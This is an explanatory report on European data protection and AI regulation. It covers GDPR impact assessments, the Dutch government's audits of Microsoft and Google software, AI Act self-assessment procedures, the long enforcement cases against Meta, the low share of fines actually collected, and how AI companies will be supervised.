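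### The same people take on AI

Many companies gave AI Act compliance to the staff who already handled the GDPR. Bloomberg Government's *Europe’s Landmark Privacy Law Gives Companies a Playbook for AI* (2025) reports that the legal search company Jus Mundi used its GDPR team to prepare early and did not feel that this cost much more. The privacy head of the payments company Brex recommended combining the two laws' assessments into one document where they overlap.

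The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on an IAPP survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, conducted in spring 2024. It found that 77% of their organisations were working on AI governance, meaning the rules and checks a company applies to its own use of AI. Privacy teams had the main responsibility in 22%, legal and compliance teams in another 22%, and IT in 17%. Only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no extra staff in the following year.

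The profession is also building credentials and careers in AI governance. The IAPP now offers a certificate in AI governance alongside its privacy certificates, and describes itself as the professional home for both fields. In its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), median pay in the technology sector was $221,000 for technical AI governance roles and $205,000 for legal and compliance roles.

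Data protection officers are taking on work under the AI Act, although the law does not mention them and some think it should stay outside their job. A survey by CNIL, the French data protection authority, found that in organisations using or planning to use AI, 55% of officers already had the AI Act in their remit and 71% wanted the role to cover it. Only 27% said they knew the law well, and 15% of all the officers surveyed had taken any training on AI. About half lacked time or resources for AI work.

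In Sentinella and colleagues' survey, 67% of respondents at organisations where the privacy team led on AI were confident that they could comply with the AI Act, a significantly higher share than at other organisations. They answered before the Act had entered into force, and seem to have been confident before they knew what compliance would involve. Experience with the GDPR may justify some of this confidence, since a team that has already mapped its company's data has a head start. The confidence may also mean that respondents expect the Act to require documents they already know how to produce.

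The organisations that French officers work for buy 73% of the AI systems they use from outside, and 53% of officers said that documenting these systems, or getting documentation from suppliers, was a challenge. An employer that buys a CV-screening tool depends on what the vendor chooses to reveal, much as it depends on the terms its cloud provider offers. The AI Act puts duties directly on the provider, so the buyer has more to rely on than a contract. But an officer without technical training would struggle to tell whether a long technical file is thorough.

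If Edelman and Waldman are right, combined assessments will probably spread from company to company through consultants, software and certificates, and become the accepted sign of compliance before anyone knows whether they make AI systems safer. The AI Act could speed this up. Once official technical standards exist, the law will presume that a system complies if its provider follows them, at least until an authority shows that the system falls short. American employers, by contrast, had to wait for judges to accept their procedures.

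Bamberger and Mulligan's findings suggest that AI products will change where a regulator is active and hard to predict, and where someone senior inside the company can act on the threat. Few French officers are in that position today. The AI Act's long lists of required documents also look more like the old Spanish and French rules than the open-ended American one, so both theories suggest that the documentation duties will lead to paperwork rather than changes to products. The theories differ more over open-ended duties, such as reducing a system's risks to an acceptable level. For those duties, a demanding regulator could give privacy staff the kind of influence the strongest American officers had.

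A company that wants its officer to have such influence over AI faces two legal problems. The GDPR protects officers when they advise on personal data, but the AI Act creates no equivalent post, so that protection may not cover a dispute about, say, a system's accuracy. And if the company asks its officer to approve AI systems that use personal data, the officer may end up deciding how the company uses that data, which is the conflict of interests the Court described in X-FAB.

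## Did impact assessments change the products they assessed?

Impact assessments have changed some products, but there is little evidence that they do so routinely. Most organisations assess their own plans, keep the results to themselves and seldom consult a regulator. The clearest success came from the Dutch government, which paid consultants to assess Microsoft's office software, published their findings and used its size as a customer to get changes. The AI Act also relies on self-assessment for most high-risk systems, though it requires more testing and requires organisations to send some results to an authority.

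### How a GDPR assessment works

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The duty always applies to automated profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. For other plans, the regulators' joint guidance lists nine warning signs, such as new technology or vulnerable people, and two are usually enough to require an assessment. The company itself decides whether its plan needs one.

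The guidance divides the work into seven steps, listed by Hansen, Runge and colleagues (2026), in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*. Suppose a supermarket chain wants to track its delivery vans by GPS. It would:

1. Describe what data it will collect, why, and who will see it.
2. Judge whether the tracking is necessary and proportionate.
3. List the safeguards it already plans.
4. Assess the risks to the drivers' rights and freedoms.
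5. Choose measures to reduce those risks.
6. Document the result.
7. Monitor the tracking and review the assessment when the risks change.

A useful assessment might show that the chain needs each van's position during deliveries but not during the driver's lunch break, and its engineers would then switch off tracking during breaks. A poor one might cover only the risk that hackers steal the data.

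The chain does not have to publish the assessment. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, and seek the drivers' views "where appropriate". Under Article 36, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts tracking, but only if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. The authority has up to eight weeks to advise, or fourteen in complex cases, and can prohibit the plan.

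Whether that happens depends on the company's own estimates, which nobody outside the company checks. One common method scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Suppose the chain rates severity at 4 and treats any score of 12 or more as high. If it estimates that its safeguards cut likelihood from 4 to 2, the score falls from 16 to 8 and it need not consult anyone, but if it estimates a cut to only 3, the score is 12 and it must.

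### How good the assessments were

Nobody knows how many assessments companies have written, because the GDPR did not create a register of them. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 45 studies, only four of them quantitative, and found little evidence that the assessments are effective.

The best evidence on quality comes from the EU's own institutions, which follow a separate law with very similar duties. Their regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), can demand to see their assessments. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presents preliminary results from 72 institutions. The institutions had carried out 242 assessments since 2018, compared with 17 at the time of the previous survey in 2020, but 41 of the 72 had carried out one or none.

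The EDPS examined 79 assessments and found "lots of box-ticking". In 37 of them, the institution had not adequately assessed the risks to people's rights and freedoms, which is the main purpose of an assessment. Institutions relied too heavily on methods from information security, which are designed to find failures such as leaks and can miss harm from a system that works as planned. Some institutions ignored risks they had identified. Only three assessments recorded that anyone had consulted representatives of the people affected.

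The EDPS had asked for recent assessments where the institutions decided not to consult it, so the sample leaves out the cases they considered most serious and may have handled more carefully. But companies have stronger commercial reasons to approve their own plans, so there is no reason to assume their assessments are better.

People who work on assessments tend to think well of them. In a survey by Hansen's team, 17 of the 29 respondents rated their organisation's results good or very good, and only one rated them poor. The respondents may have had little to compare those results with. Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals in 17 countries for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, and 12 said they had no explicit standard for a good assessment.

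Timing often limited what an assessment could change. Several of the professionals said that organisations usually treat assessments as an afterthought and do them when the product is harder to alter. Some organisations also use the initial screening form to avoid the full assessment. One consultant warned that staff can answer "no" without thinking if the form asks only whether a project uses personal data, and said that a question about names or fingerprints is harder to evade.

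Some interviewees also described substantive compliance. One adviser said they would stop a project if the overall risk was too high, and a manager described deleting data and restricting how colleagues could use it. But Wairimu and colleagues recruited interviewees through professional networks, which probably reached people who take assessments more seriously than most.

Better forms may help a little. García Sánchez reports that the best results came from checklists with full instructions and examples, especially those that made people explain each box they ticked. But *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023) found that manuals and templates were useful mainly for demonstrating compliance, and less useful for protecting data. The EDPB published a draft template for the whole EU in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes draft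 DPIA template for public consultation* (2026).

### What regulators did about weak assessments

Authorities have fined organisations over missing or inadequate assessments, often together with other violations. In 2019 Sweden's authority fined a school for using facial recognition to take attendance without an adequate assessment and without consulting the authority. The fine was about €19,000, and the maximum was almost €1 million, according to a guide by IBM. In December 2025 a French company was fined €3.5 million, partly for breaching Article 35.

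Organisations rarely consulted an authority in advance. The EDPS had expected few requests from EU institutions, but received even fewer. Several institutions had never consulted it because they had always concluded that their safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Some of these conclusions may have been right, but nearly half of the assessments the EDPS examined had not properly assessed the risks to people.

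Consulting the authority can also delay a project. One adviser interviewed by Wairimu's team wanted a binding deadline for replies because staff shortages at authorities caused long waits. Five of the 26 professionals complained that authorities did not follow up on assessments. A company that writes a weak assessment therefore has little reason to expect questions unless a complaint or a data breach draws attention to it.

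### The Dutch government and its software suppliers

The Dutch government used Microsoft software on about 300,000 workstations in ministries, courts, the police and the tax authority. One office in the Ministry of Justice and Security negotiated with Microsoft for all these bodies. In 2018 that office hired the consultancy Privacy Company to assess Office ProPlus, the version of Office installed on computers. The consultants studied diagnostic data, the information the software sends Microsoft about how people use it.

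Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* calls the results "alarming" because of the data Microsoft collected about users' behaviour. The ministry published the full assessment on 7 November 2018. Rijksoverheid's *Memo* (2019), a progress note by the Dutch government, says that Office did not meet all the GDPR's requirements and that both Microsoft and the government needed to make changes.

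Microsoft and the government agreed on new privacy terms in May 2019. According to Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps*, Microsoft would handle personal data in its online services only on the government's behalf and for three defined purposes. It would not use the data for profiling, market research or advertising, and the government could audit Microsoft.

The consultants then reassessed the software and found that Microsoft had used technical, organisational and contractual changes to deal with all eight risks they had identified in Office ProPlus (Privacy Company, *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software*). Microsoft (2019) also credits its talks with the ministry and other customers for new privacy tools it announced.

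In July 2019 the consultants found that Microsoft had not yet applied the improvements to Office's web and mobile versions, which still had six high risks. Microsoft promised to fix those too. Without the extra assessment, the government might have assumed that the new contract had solved the problem in every version.

The ministry hired the same firm for further assessments, beginning with Google's G Suite Enterprise (Privacy Company, 2019), where the consultants also found high risks. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using Google's software before the new school year unless Google resolved the problems. Google agreed to new terms that July.

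These assessments differed from the usual kind in several ways:

- **Authors:** The consultants worked for the customer and had no product to launch.
- **Publication:** Other customers and regulators could read the findings and raise them with Microsoft.
- **Buying power:** Microsoft had a large contract to protect.
- **Repeat testing:** The government could see whether promised changes had reached the software.

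The Dutch case alone cannot show which difference mattered most, but having outsiders write the assessment was probably not enough by itself. In the EDPS survey, none of the best practices came from outsourced assessments. A consultant hired by a company that wants to launch a product may feel much the same pressure as the company's own staff.

Buying power was probably essential, since the largest suppliers seldom renegotiate with small customers. But when a large customer publishes its assessment, smaller customers can use the findings and may benefit from changes to the product.

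An adviser interviewed by Wairimu's team described a similar approach, which they called "umbrella" assessments. These examine a cloud service without naming an organisation as the controller, so assessors can describe problems without exposing a client to a fine. The adviser had also used institutional bargaining power to win audit rights, letting independent auditors check, for example, whether a provider deleted data on time.

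The favourable account of the Dutch negotiations comes mostly from the parties involved. Privacy Company sells assessments and checked the results of its own work, and Microsoft wanted to reassure its customers. Still, the contract terms and software changes are more concrete than most evidence of what assessments achieve.

### Codes of conduct and certificates

The GDPR also lets companies seek outside approval of their practices. An industry association can write a code of conduct, and once a regulator approves it, an independent body monitors the private companies that join. A company can also get a certificate for a particular use of data by passing an audit against approved criteria.

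Codes of conduct and certification both started slowly. Regulators approved the first two EU-wide codes in 2021, three years after the GDPR took effect, and both covered cloud services. The EDPB did not approve the first Europe-wide certification, Europrivacy, until October 2022.

The limited legal reward for following a code or getting certified may be one reason. *Data protection impact assessment and prior consultation*, the UK's copy of the GDPR section, states that an impact assessment must take account of a company's compliance with an approved code. But neither a code nor a certificate creates a legal presumption that the company complies with the GDPR. The AI Act's official technical standards do create a presumption of compliance with that Act, so AI providers have a stronger reason to follow them.

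### How the AI Act's self-assessments work

The table shows the AI Act's main procedures for stand-alone high-risk systems, as amended by the AI Omnibus.

| Procedure | Who carries it out | What others receive without asking | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption for a listed system (Article 6(3)) | Provider | An entry in a public register | The entry no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasons |
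| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Instructions that warn deployers about known risks | None |
| Internal control (Article 43) | Provider | A CE mark and a register entry | Simplified documentation for more companies |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Some deployers | Results for the authority and, from most public bodies, a public summary | Deployers may reuse parts of a GDPR assessment |

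#### Deciding whether the rules apply

To qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), a listed system must pose no significant risk and do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, spot patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for a later assessment. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format could therefore qualify. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, which rules out a tool that scores candidates on their experience and personality.

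As with the GDPR screening form, the company that would have to do the extra work decides whether it is necessary. The public register is an improvement, because outsiders can see which systems providers have exempted and which of the four conditions they rely on. But the register no longer includes the provider's reasoning, although authorities can request it, according to the European Union.

#### Managing the risks

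Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the risks from normal use and foreseeable misuse. The provider must reduce them through the system's design as far as technically feasible, then through other safeguards, and finally by informing and training deployers. Any remaining risks must be acceptable, and the provider must update its analysis with data from the system's use.

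Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act specifically requires testing before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. The provider of a CV-screening system might decide not to sell it if equally qualified men and women receive noticeably different scores. Such a test could reveal a problem that a written assessment would miss. However, the provider normally chooses both the measure and the threshold, so it could pick a test its system will pass.

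#### Certifying the system

Before selling a CV-screening system, the provider checks it through "internal control". It verifies its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the law's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system. No outsider has examined the system, though a buyer might take the mark as proof of an independent test. Even a provider of biometric systems can certify its own system if it fully applies the official standards.

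Some checks are possible later, because the AI Omnibus lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, obtain the documentation through market surveillance authorities. According to Orrick, it also extends simplified documentation to companies with fewer than 750 employees, subject to financial limits. This saves companies work but may give authorities less to examine.

#### Writing the standards

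The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such terms into technical instructions. The Commission requests them, and European standards organisations write them with the help of industry experts. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. If the organisations do not produce suitable standards, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" with the same effect.

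The European Union postponed the high-risk rules, partly because these standards were late. It also told the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws, so that a medical device manufacturer, for instance, can follow one set.

The content of the standards could determine how much self-assessment achieves. If a standard specifies how to test hiring software for bias and what result is acceptable, a provider cannot choose an easy test. If it only requires a procedure for testing bias, a weak procedure with good records might be enough to comply.

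#### Assessing the effect on people's rights

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys CV-screening software is exempt, although it will often need a GDPR assessment.

Before first use, the deployer must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system. It must also identify who could suffer harm and what kind, explain how people will oversee the system, and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how to handle complaints. It must then send the results to the market surveillance authority. Public bodies must generally add a summary to the EU database, but policing and migration uses don't require a public summary. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an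 authority may never learn that an assessment exists.

Only five of the 26 professionals interviewed in early 2025 had carried out a fundamental rights assessment, and several said there was no accepted method. The AI Office must provide a questionnaire for these assessments, but it will not give deployers more influence over their suppliers.

One researcher told Wairimu's team that deployers may be unable to fix risks in a system built by a more powerful provider. A small town that finds bias in its supplier's software can refuse to use the software, but may not be able to get it changed. A national government buying for hundreds of towns could publish the assessment and make fixing the bias a condition of the contract.

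## Why did cases against the largest companies take so long?

Cases against the largest technology companies took years because they went through several stages. One national authority, usually Ireland's, had to investigate, other authorities could then dispute its conclusions, and the company could appeal. The GDPR set deadlines for some of these steps but none for the investigation. The privacy group noyb complained about Meta's advertising on Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect, and the Irish authority took four years and seven months to reach a decision. Three years later, Meta was still revising the choices it gave users.

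### The path of a cross-border case

Suppose a woman in Vienna believes that Facebook uses her data illegally. Her case can go through six stages:

1. She complains to the Austrian authority, or a group such as noyb does so on her behalf.
2. The Austrian authority works out where Facebook has its main EU base and sends the complaint to the authority there, which leads the case.
3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities of the other countries concerned.
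4. Those authorities have four weeks to object. The lead authority can revise its draft or refer the dispute to the EDPB, the board on which all the national authorities sit.
5. The EDPB votes on the disputed points, and the lead authority must adopt a final decision that follows the result.
6. The company can appeal. In Ireland it has 28 days to do so, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026).

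Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have their EU base in Ireland, and Amazon has its base in Luxembourg, as noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) points out. A complaint about Facebook therefore goes to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, whether the user lives in Vienna or Lisbon. If the commission falls behind, other authorities can normally do little but wait. Its interpretation of the law also becomes the starting point for all of Europe.

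The Irish authority still has many large cases open. In February 2026 it began another inquiry into the social network X, this time over the Grok AI system, while inquiries into TikTok, Google and Meta continued. In October 2026, 408 of the 890 cases that noyb had brought across Europe were still pending.

### Eight years of Meta's advertising

noyb's complaints of 25 May 2018 concerned the legal basis for personalised advertising. An Austrian user complained about Facebook and a Belgian user about Instagram. The table shows what someone who did not want Meta to track them for advertising could do at each point.

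| Date | Meta's legal position | What the user could do | Time since the complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Advertising is part of the contract | Leave | None |
| January 2023 | Ireland rejects the contract argument | Leave | 4 years 7 months |
| April 2023 | Advertising is a legitimate interest | Send Meta an objection | 4 years 10 months |
| November 2023 | Users consent or subscribe | Pay or leave | 5 years 5 months |
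| November 2024 | As before, with a free option that uses less data | Find that option on a later screen and put up with ad breaks | 6 years 5 months |
| January 2026 | The same options on redesigned screens | Much the same, with fewer misleading messages on the way | 7 years 7 months |

#### The contract argument

Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Meta changed its terms of service, which users had to accept to keep their accounts. It argued that personalised advertising was part of the service, so it needed users' data to perform its contract with them and did not have to ask for their consent. If that argument had succeeded, other companies could have avoided asking for consent by describing their advertising in their terms.

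The Irish authority's draft decision accepted the argument. Other authorities objected that accepting it would turn the GDPR into a formality (Zhou, *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The EDPB overruled the Irish position in December 2022, and the final decisions are dated 31 December (Data Protection Commission, *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, 2022).

Ireland's data regulator fined Meta €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram and gave it three months to comply, according to SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland nearly €400 million* (2023). The violations included failing to tell users clearly how Meta used their data.

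The objections added time, but they also changed the result. If the other authorities had accepted the Irish draft, the case would have ended sooner and Meta could have kept relying on its contract argument. The delay therefore came partly from slow investigation and partly from disagreement among the authorities about what the law meant, which they could not settle until the lead authority had finished its draft.

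#### From legitimate interests to pay or consent

In April 2023 Meta switched to "legitimate interests", another of the GDPR's legal bases. Users could object, but tracking remained the default. That July the Court of Justice ruled that Meta needed consent for this kind of advertising, in a case that began with a 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority. The Court also mentioned that Meta could offer an equivalent service to people who refused consent, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

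From November 2023, Meta's next model required users to either consent to full tracking or pay a monthly subscription for a version without ads. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that noyb puts consent rates under such models at more than 99% and calls the result "fake consent", while the advertising trade body IAB Europe defends the models as a legitimate way to fund content. Few people will pay every month to refuse something they could accept for free, so a high consent rate is weak evidence of how many people want tracking.

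*Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, attributes Meta's new offer mainly to the Digital Markets Act (DMA) rather than to the GDPR case. The DMA, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms, requires Meta to obtain consent that meets the GDPR's standard before it uses data from other companies for advertising. It also requires Meta to offer an equivalent service with less personalised ads to people who refuse.

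#### A third option, several screens in

In November 2024 Meta added a free option with less personalised ads. Users first chose between paying and seeing ads. Those who chose ads then saw a message saying they were "all set", and only after that could they choose how personalised the ads would be. BEUC thinks most people stopped at the message and never saw the new option, which is plausible, but BEUC didn't measure it.

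The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, decided in April 2025 that Meta's original pay-or-consent offer had broken the law. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* reports that the decision covers only March to November 2024, when users had just two choices. Meta is challenging the resulting €200 million fine in court. It is also contesting a 2024 EDPB opinion on pay-or-consent models.

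Under threat of further penalties, Meta promised another redesign for January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) described the redesign as an "effective choice" and the first of its kind on Meta's services. BEUC tested the new screens and found that the "all set" message had gone, but the first screen still offered only a subscription or ads. BEUC also thought full personalisation was probably the default for most people, because Meta carried over their previous setting.

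Even users who find the less personalised option get a worse service. Meta interrupts their browsing with ad breaks, although having less data about them doesn't make the breaks necessary. It also warns them that their ads will be less relevant. For full personalisation, Meta describes the benefits but not the tracking involved.

The Commission has said it will collect evidence on how many people choose each option. This could help settle the disagreement, since very low take-up of the option with less tracking would suggest that the design still steers people towards tracking.

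Meta changed its legal argument faster than data protection authorities could rule on it, so a decision about one argument did little to settle the next. Whether the consent Meta now relies on is valid under the GDPR remains open. Eight of BEUC's member organisations complained to the authorities about pay-or-consent in February 2024, and BEUC was still asking for a decision in March 2026.

### Large fines, little of the money collected

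European authorities had imposed €7.1 billion in fines by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Ireland imposed €4.04 billion of this, or 57%, including eight of the ten largest fines. France imposed €1.1 billion, though that includes some fines under ePrivacy law. Luxembourg imposed €747 million, almost all of it in one fine against Amazon. These three countries account for about 83% of the total.

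Ireland imposed the record fine, €1.2 billion, on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Nine of the ten largest fines were against big technology companies. The total value of fines therefore depends on a small number of cases, and one large decision can make a year good or bad for enforcement.

The Irish authority has collected very little of the money it is owed, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026).

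| Year of fine | Imposed | Collected by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 |
| 2021 | €225 million | €800,000 |
| 2022 | Just over €1 billion | €17 million |
| 2023 | €1.55 billion | €815,000 |
| 2024 | €652 million | €582,500 |

Across all years, the authority had collected about €20 million in fines, or 0.5% of the total. Meta can therefore have paid only a small part of the €390 million for Facebook and Instagram, whether that counts towards 2022 or 2023.

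Ireland's Data Protection Commission replies that most of these cases are under appeal and that it cannot legally collect the money yet. Under Irish law, a company does not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it. If the company does not appeal, the authority must ask a court to confirm the fine, and the company then has 28 days to pay. If the company appeals, the authority has to wait for the outcome.

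The authority has a good defense against the charge that it has failed to collect its fines, since Irish lawmakers made the rule that delays payment and companies have a right to appeal. The rule does not explain why investigations took so long. It also gives companies a strong reason to appeal, because they can use the money in the meantime.

Appeals can take years even when the company loses. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and a court upheld the fine in March 2025. Amazon was reportedly considering a further appeal when DLA Piper published its survey.

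DLA Piper notes that companies have successfully appealed against fines in most of the countries it covers, so the €7.1 billion overstates what they will eventually pay. In 2020 a German court cut a fine against the telecoms company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000.

### Is one fine in 77 cases too few?

noyb analysed EDPB statistics for 2018 to 2023 and found that 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities ended in a fine, or about one in 77. The count includes both complaints and investigations that authorities started themselves.

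| Authority | Share of cases ending in a fine |
|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% |
| Ireland | 0.26% |
| France | 0.10% |
| Netherlands | 0.03% |

noyb compares these figures with traffic enforcement. In 2022 the Spanish authority received 15,128 complaints and issued 378 fines, while Spanish police issued 3.7 million speeding tickets. noyb argues that authorities could handle clear violations, such as unlawful cookie banners and ignored requests for data, in a similarly standardised way.

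But the share of cases fined is a poor measure of enforcement, because many complaints are minor or end in a settlement. If a gym ignores a former member's request for her data but sends it after the regulator calls, she has what she wanted, and a fine might be disproportionate. Other complaints are mistaken, and several people may complain about the same violation. The speeding comparison is also weak. A camera records the offence and the speed together, but an authority often has to establish what a company did with someone's data and whether it was legal.

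The measure also does not account for the size of the fines. France fined companies in only one case in a thousand but ranks second in Europe by total amount fined. Slovakia has the highest rate of fines per case but issued none of the largest ones. Differences in record-keeping may also explain some of the gap between countries, if one authority opens a case for every query and another only for formal complaints.

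noyb's complaint about settlements is harder to dismiss. It says that most of its own cases drag on for years before ending in a settlement or a rejection. A settlement may satisfy the person who complained, but a private one gives other companies no warning, and privacy professionals told noyb that fines against other companies influence their own. The share of valid complaints that led a company to change its conduct, and how long that took, would be a better guide than the share that ended in a fine.

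### Money, staff and willingness to act

Authorities often say they need more resources to decide cases faster. The Irish Times reports that the Irish authority has sought a €10 million budget increase to hire more staff. Large cases take a lot of work because the authority has to understand a company's systems, answer its lawyers and prepare a decision that will survive an appeal.

noyb doubts that money is the main obstacle. Authorities' budgets grew by as much as 130% between 2020 and 2024, according to its analysis. The Dutch budget grew by 62% over that period without a significant increase in fines. In 2023 the Dutch authority spent almost €37 million and imposed €1.98 million in fines, a gap that noyb says stronger enforcement could close.

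A regulator does not need to cover its budget with fines. It also advises companies and answers the public, and it would collect no fines if companies obeyed the law. In Ireland, fines go to the state's central fund, so collecting more would not automatically pay for more investigators. Still, the Dutch figures suggest that a larger budget alone does not produce more fines.

noyb blames a lack of political will. Its two largest cases against Meta led to fines of almost €1.6 billion, but only after the EDPB intervened. Overall, it says its litigation produced €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in fines imposed across the EU between 2018 and 2023. noyb has an obvious interest in that figure. It is nevertheless striking that one campaign group could claim almost 40% of the total, and it suggests that large cases depended heavily on someone outside the authorities pushing them forward.

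The contract dispute supports part of noyb's argument. More staff might have produced the Irish draft earlier but would not necessarily have changed its conclusion.

### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU has now set deadlines for the investigation stage. The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) covers cross-border cases and applies from 2 April 2027. The last column shows when each deadline would have fallen for the Facebook and Instagram complaints.

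| Step | Deadline | For complaints made on 25 May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to the lead authority | Six weeks after the complaint | 6 July 2018 |
| Lead authority confirms its role | Six weeks after the transfer | 17 August 2018 |
| Summary of the main issues for other authorities | Three months after confirmation | 17 November 2018 |
| Draft decision | 15 months after confirmation | 17 November 2019 |
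| Draft decision in an exceptionally complex case | Up to 12 months later | 17 November 2020 |

The Irish authority adopted its final decisions 25 months after the last of these dates. Even with time for objections and an EDPB vote, the new timetable could have saved well over a year.

The early summary may matter as much as the deadlines. The lead authority must use it to set out the facts, the legal questions and the possible penalties, and other authorities then have at least four weeks to comment. If they still disagree about the scope of the investigation, the EDPB decides. With such a summary, the authorities in the Meta case could have discussed the contract argument within months.

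In return, authorities that stay silent at this stage lose most of their right to object to the scope later. This should reduce late disputes, but it requires authorities to pay attention to many foreign cases early, including some in which they may have little expertise.

Simpler cases follow shorter procedures. If the law is clear, the lead authority can skip the summary and must produce a draft within 12 months. If someone complains that a company ignored their request for data and the company then complies, the authority can close the case unless the person objects within four weeks.

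The deadlines are weak because an authority faces no penalty for missing one. A late decision is still valid, so a company cannot use the delay to escape a fine. But if someone sues the authority for failing to handle their complaint, a court can take the delay into account. And if the lead authority misses an extended deadline, an authority that had warned of an urgent need to act can take temporary measures in its own country.

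The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) expects that complicated complaints could still involve long exchanges between many parties. The regulation does not shorten court appeals. According to the law firm Matheson, it applies only to cases opened or complaints lodged after the start date. The existing noyb backlog will therefore stay under the old rules.

### How Italy avoided the one-stop-shop

Italy's data protection authority fined Meta €805 million in November 2026 without going through Ireland, Holzhofer (2026) reports in *805 Mio. Euro Bußgeld gegen Meta Platforms Ireland*. The fine concerned a Facebook feature that suggests photos for users to post. The feature was on by default, and the Android app had accessed pictures and videos on people's phones without specific consent.

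Meta argued that the Irish authority should handle the case. The Italian authority disagreed because it was enforcing Italy's version of the ePrivacy Directive, which has no one-stop-shop. The investigation began in July 2025 after a complaint from a consumer centre in Bolzano, and the case took about 16 months. Meta has 60 days to ask for separate consent and turn the feature off by default.

The Italian order shows that a national authority can act quickly against Meta when it does not have to wait for another country. However, the order protects only people in Italy, about 20 million of whom use the Android app. The comparison with the 2018 complaints is also not entirely fair, because access to a phone's photo gallery is a narrower question than the legal basis of an advertising business.

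### Who supervises AI companies

The AI Act avoids an equivalent of the Irish bottleneck by making the AI Office the only supervisor of general-purpose models. The Office can investigate a provider wherever the company has its EU base, without transferring the case or asking 26 other authorities whether they object to its draft decision.

The Commission also enforces the DMA centrally, so Meta's case under that law gives a rough idea of how fast such a system could be. The Commission found Meta in breach 13 months after the company's duties began to apply, compared with 55 months for the Irish decision. It had some advantages, including a law written for a handful of companies and a recent Court ruling that Meta needed consent. The AI Office will have to interpret newer rules on technically harder questions, such as whether a provider has done enough to prevent its model from helping with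 cyberattacks.

Central supervision also removes a safeguard. When the Irish authority accepted Meta's contract argument, other authorities could outvote it. If the AI Office accepts a weak argument from a model provider, no national authority has a comparable vote. Companies can still challenge the AI Office's fines in the EU's courts, and those appeals could be long even if the office decides quickly.

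The AI Office can now demand documents from model providers, evaluate their models and request access to them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that will use these powers has 36 people. Few companies build the most capable models, so a small team might be able to monitor them all. But it would struggle to run several deep investigations at once, especially if each provider can assign more engineers and lawyers to a case than the unit has staff.

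National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, including hiring and credit-scoring tools. An authority can act against a system sold in its country without first sending the case to the provider's home country. If it restricts the system and another authority objects within three months, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. The Italian regulator can therefore stop sales of a biased hiring tool in Italy while that dispute continues.

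This arrangement avoids one overloaded lead authority but needs competent staff in every country. Most member states were still missing from the Commission's list of contact points in April 2026, and being listed doesn't show that an authority has the money or expertise to test an AI system. The AI Act requires governments to provide adequate resources and to report on them every two years. Even so, a company may be inspected thoroughly in one country and not at all in another. Zhou expects the reliance on national authorities to repeat the GDPR's problems of uneven interpretation and weak deterrence.

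People who complain under the AI Act will also have less power to keep a case moving. Under the GDPR, an authority must handle each complaint, and the person can go to court if it does not. noyb used these rights to pursue Meta for years. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. A rejected job applicant who suspects a biased screening tool can report it, but has no comparable right to a decision on the complaint.

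## Which kinds of enforcement changed conduct?

Websites changed their consent banners most reliably when a regulator told them what was wrong, set a deadline and could fine them for ignoring it. In the UK, 585 of the 1,000 most visited sites failed the regulator's first checks, and 564 of those later passed. Countries whose regulators publish guidance tend to have better banners, but guidance alone produced no visible jump in France, which ran one of the best-documented campaigns. French sites began adding reject buttons faster just after large fines on Google and Facebook, although the regulator was also pressing many other companies at the time.

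### The reject button in France

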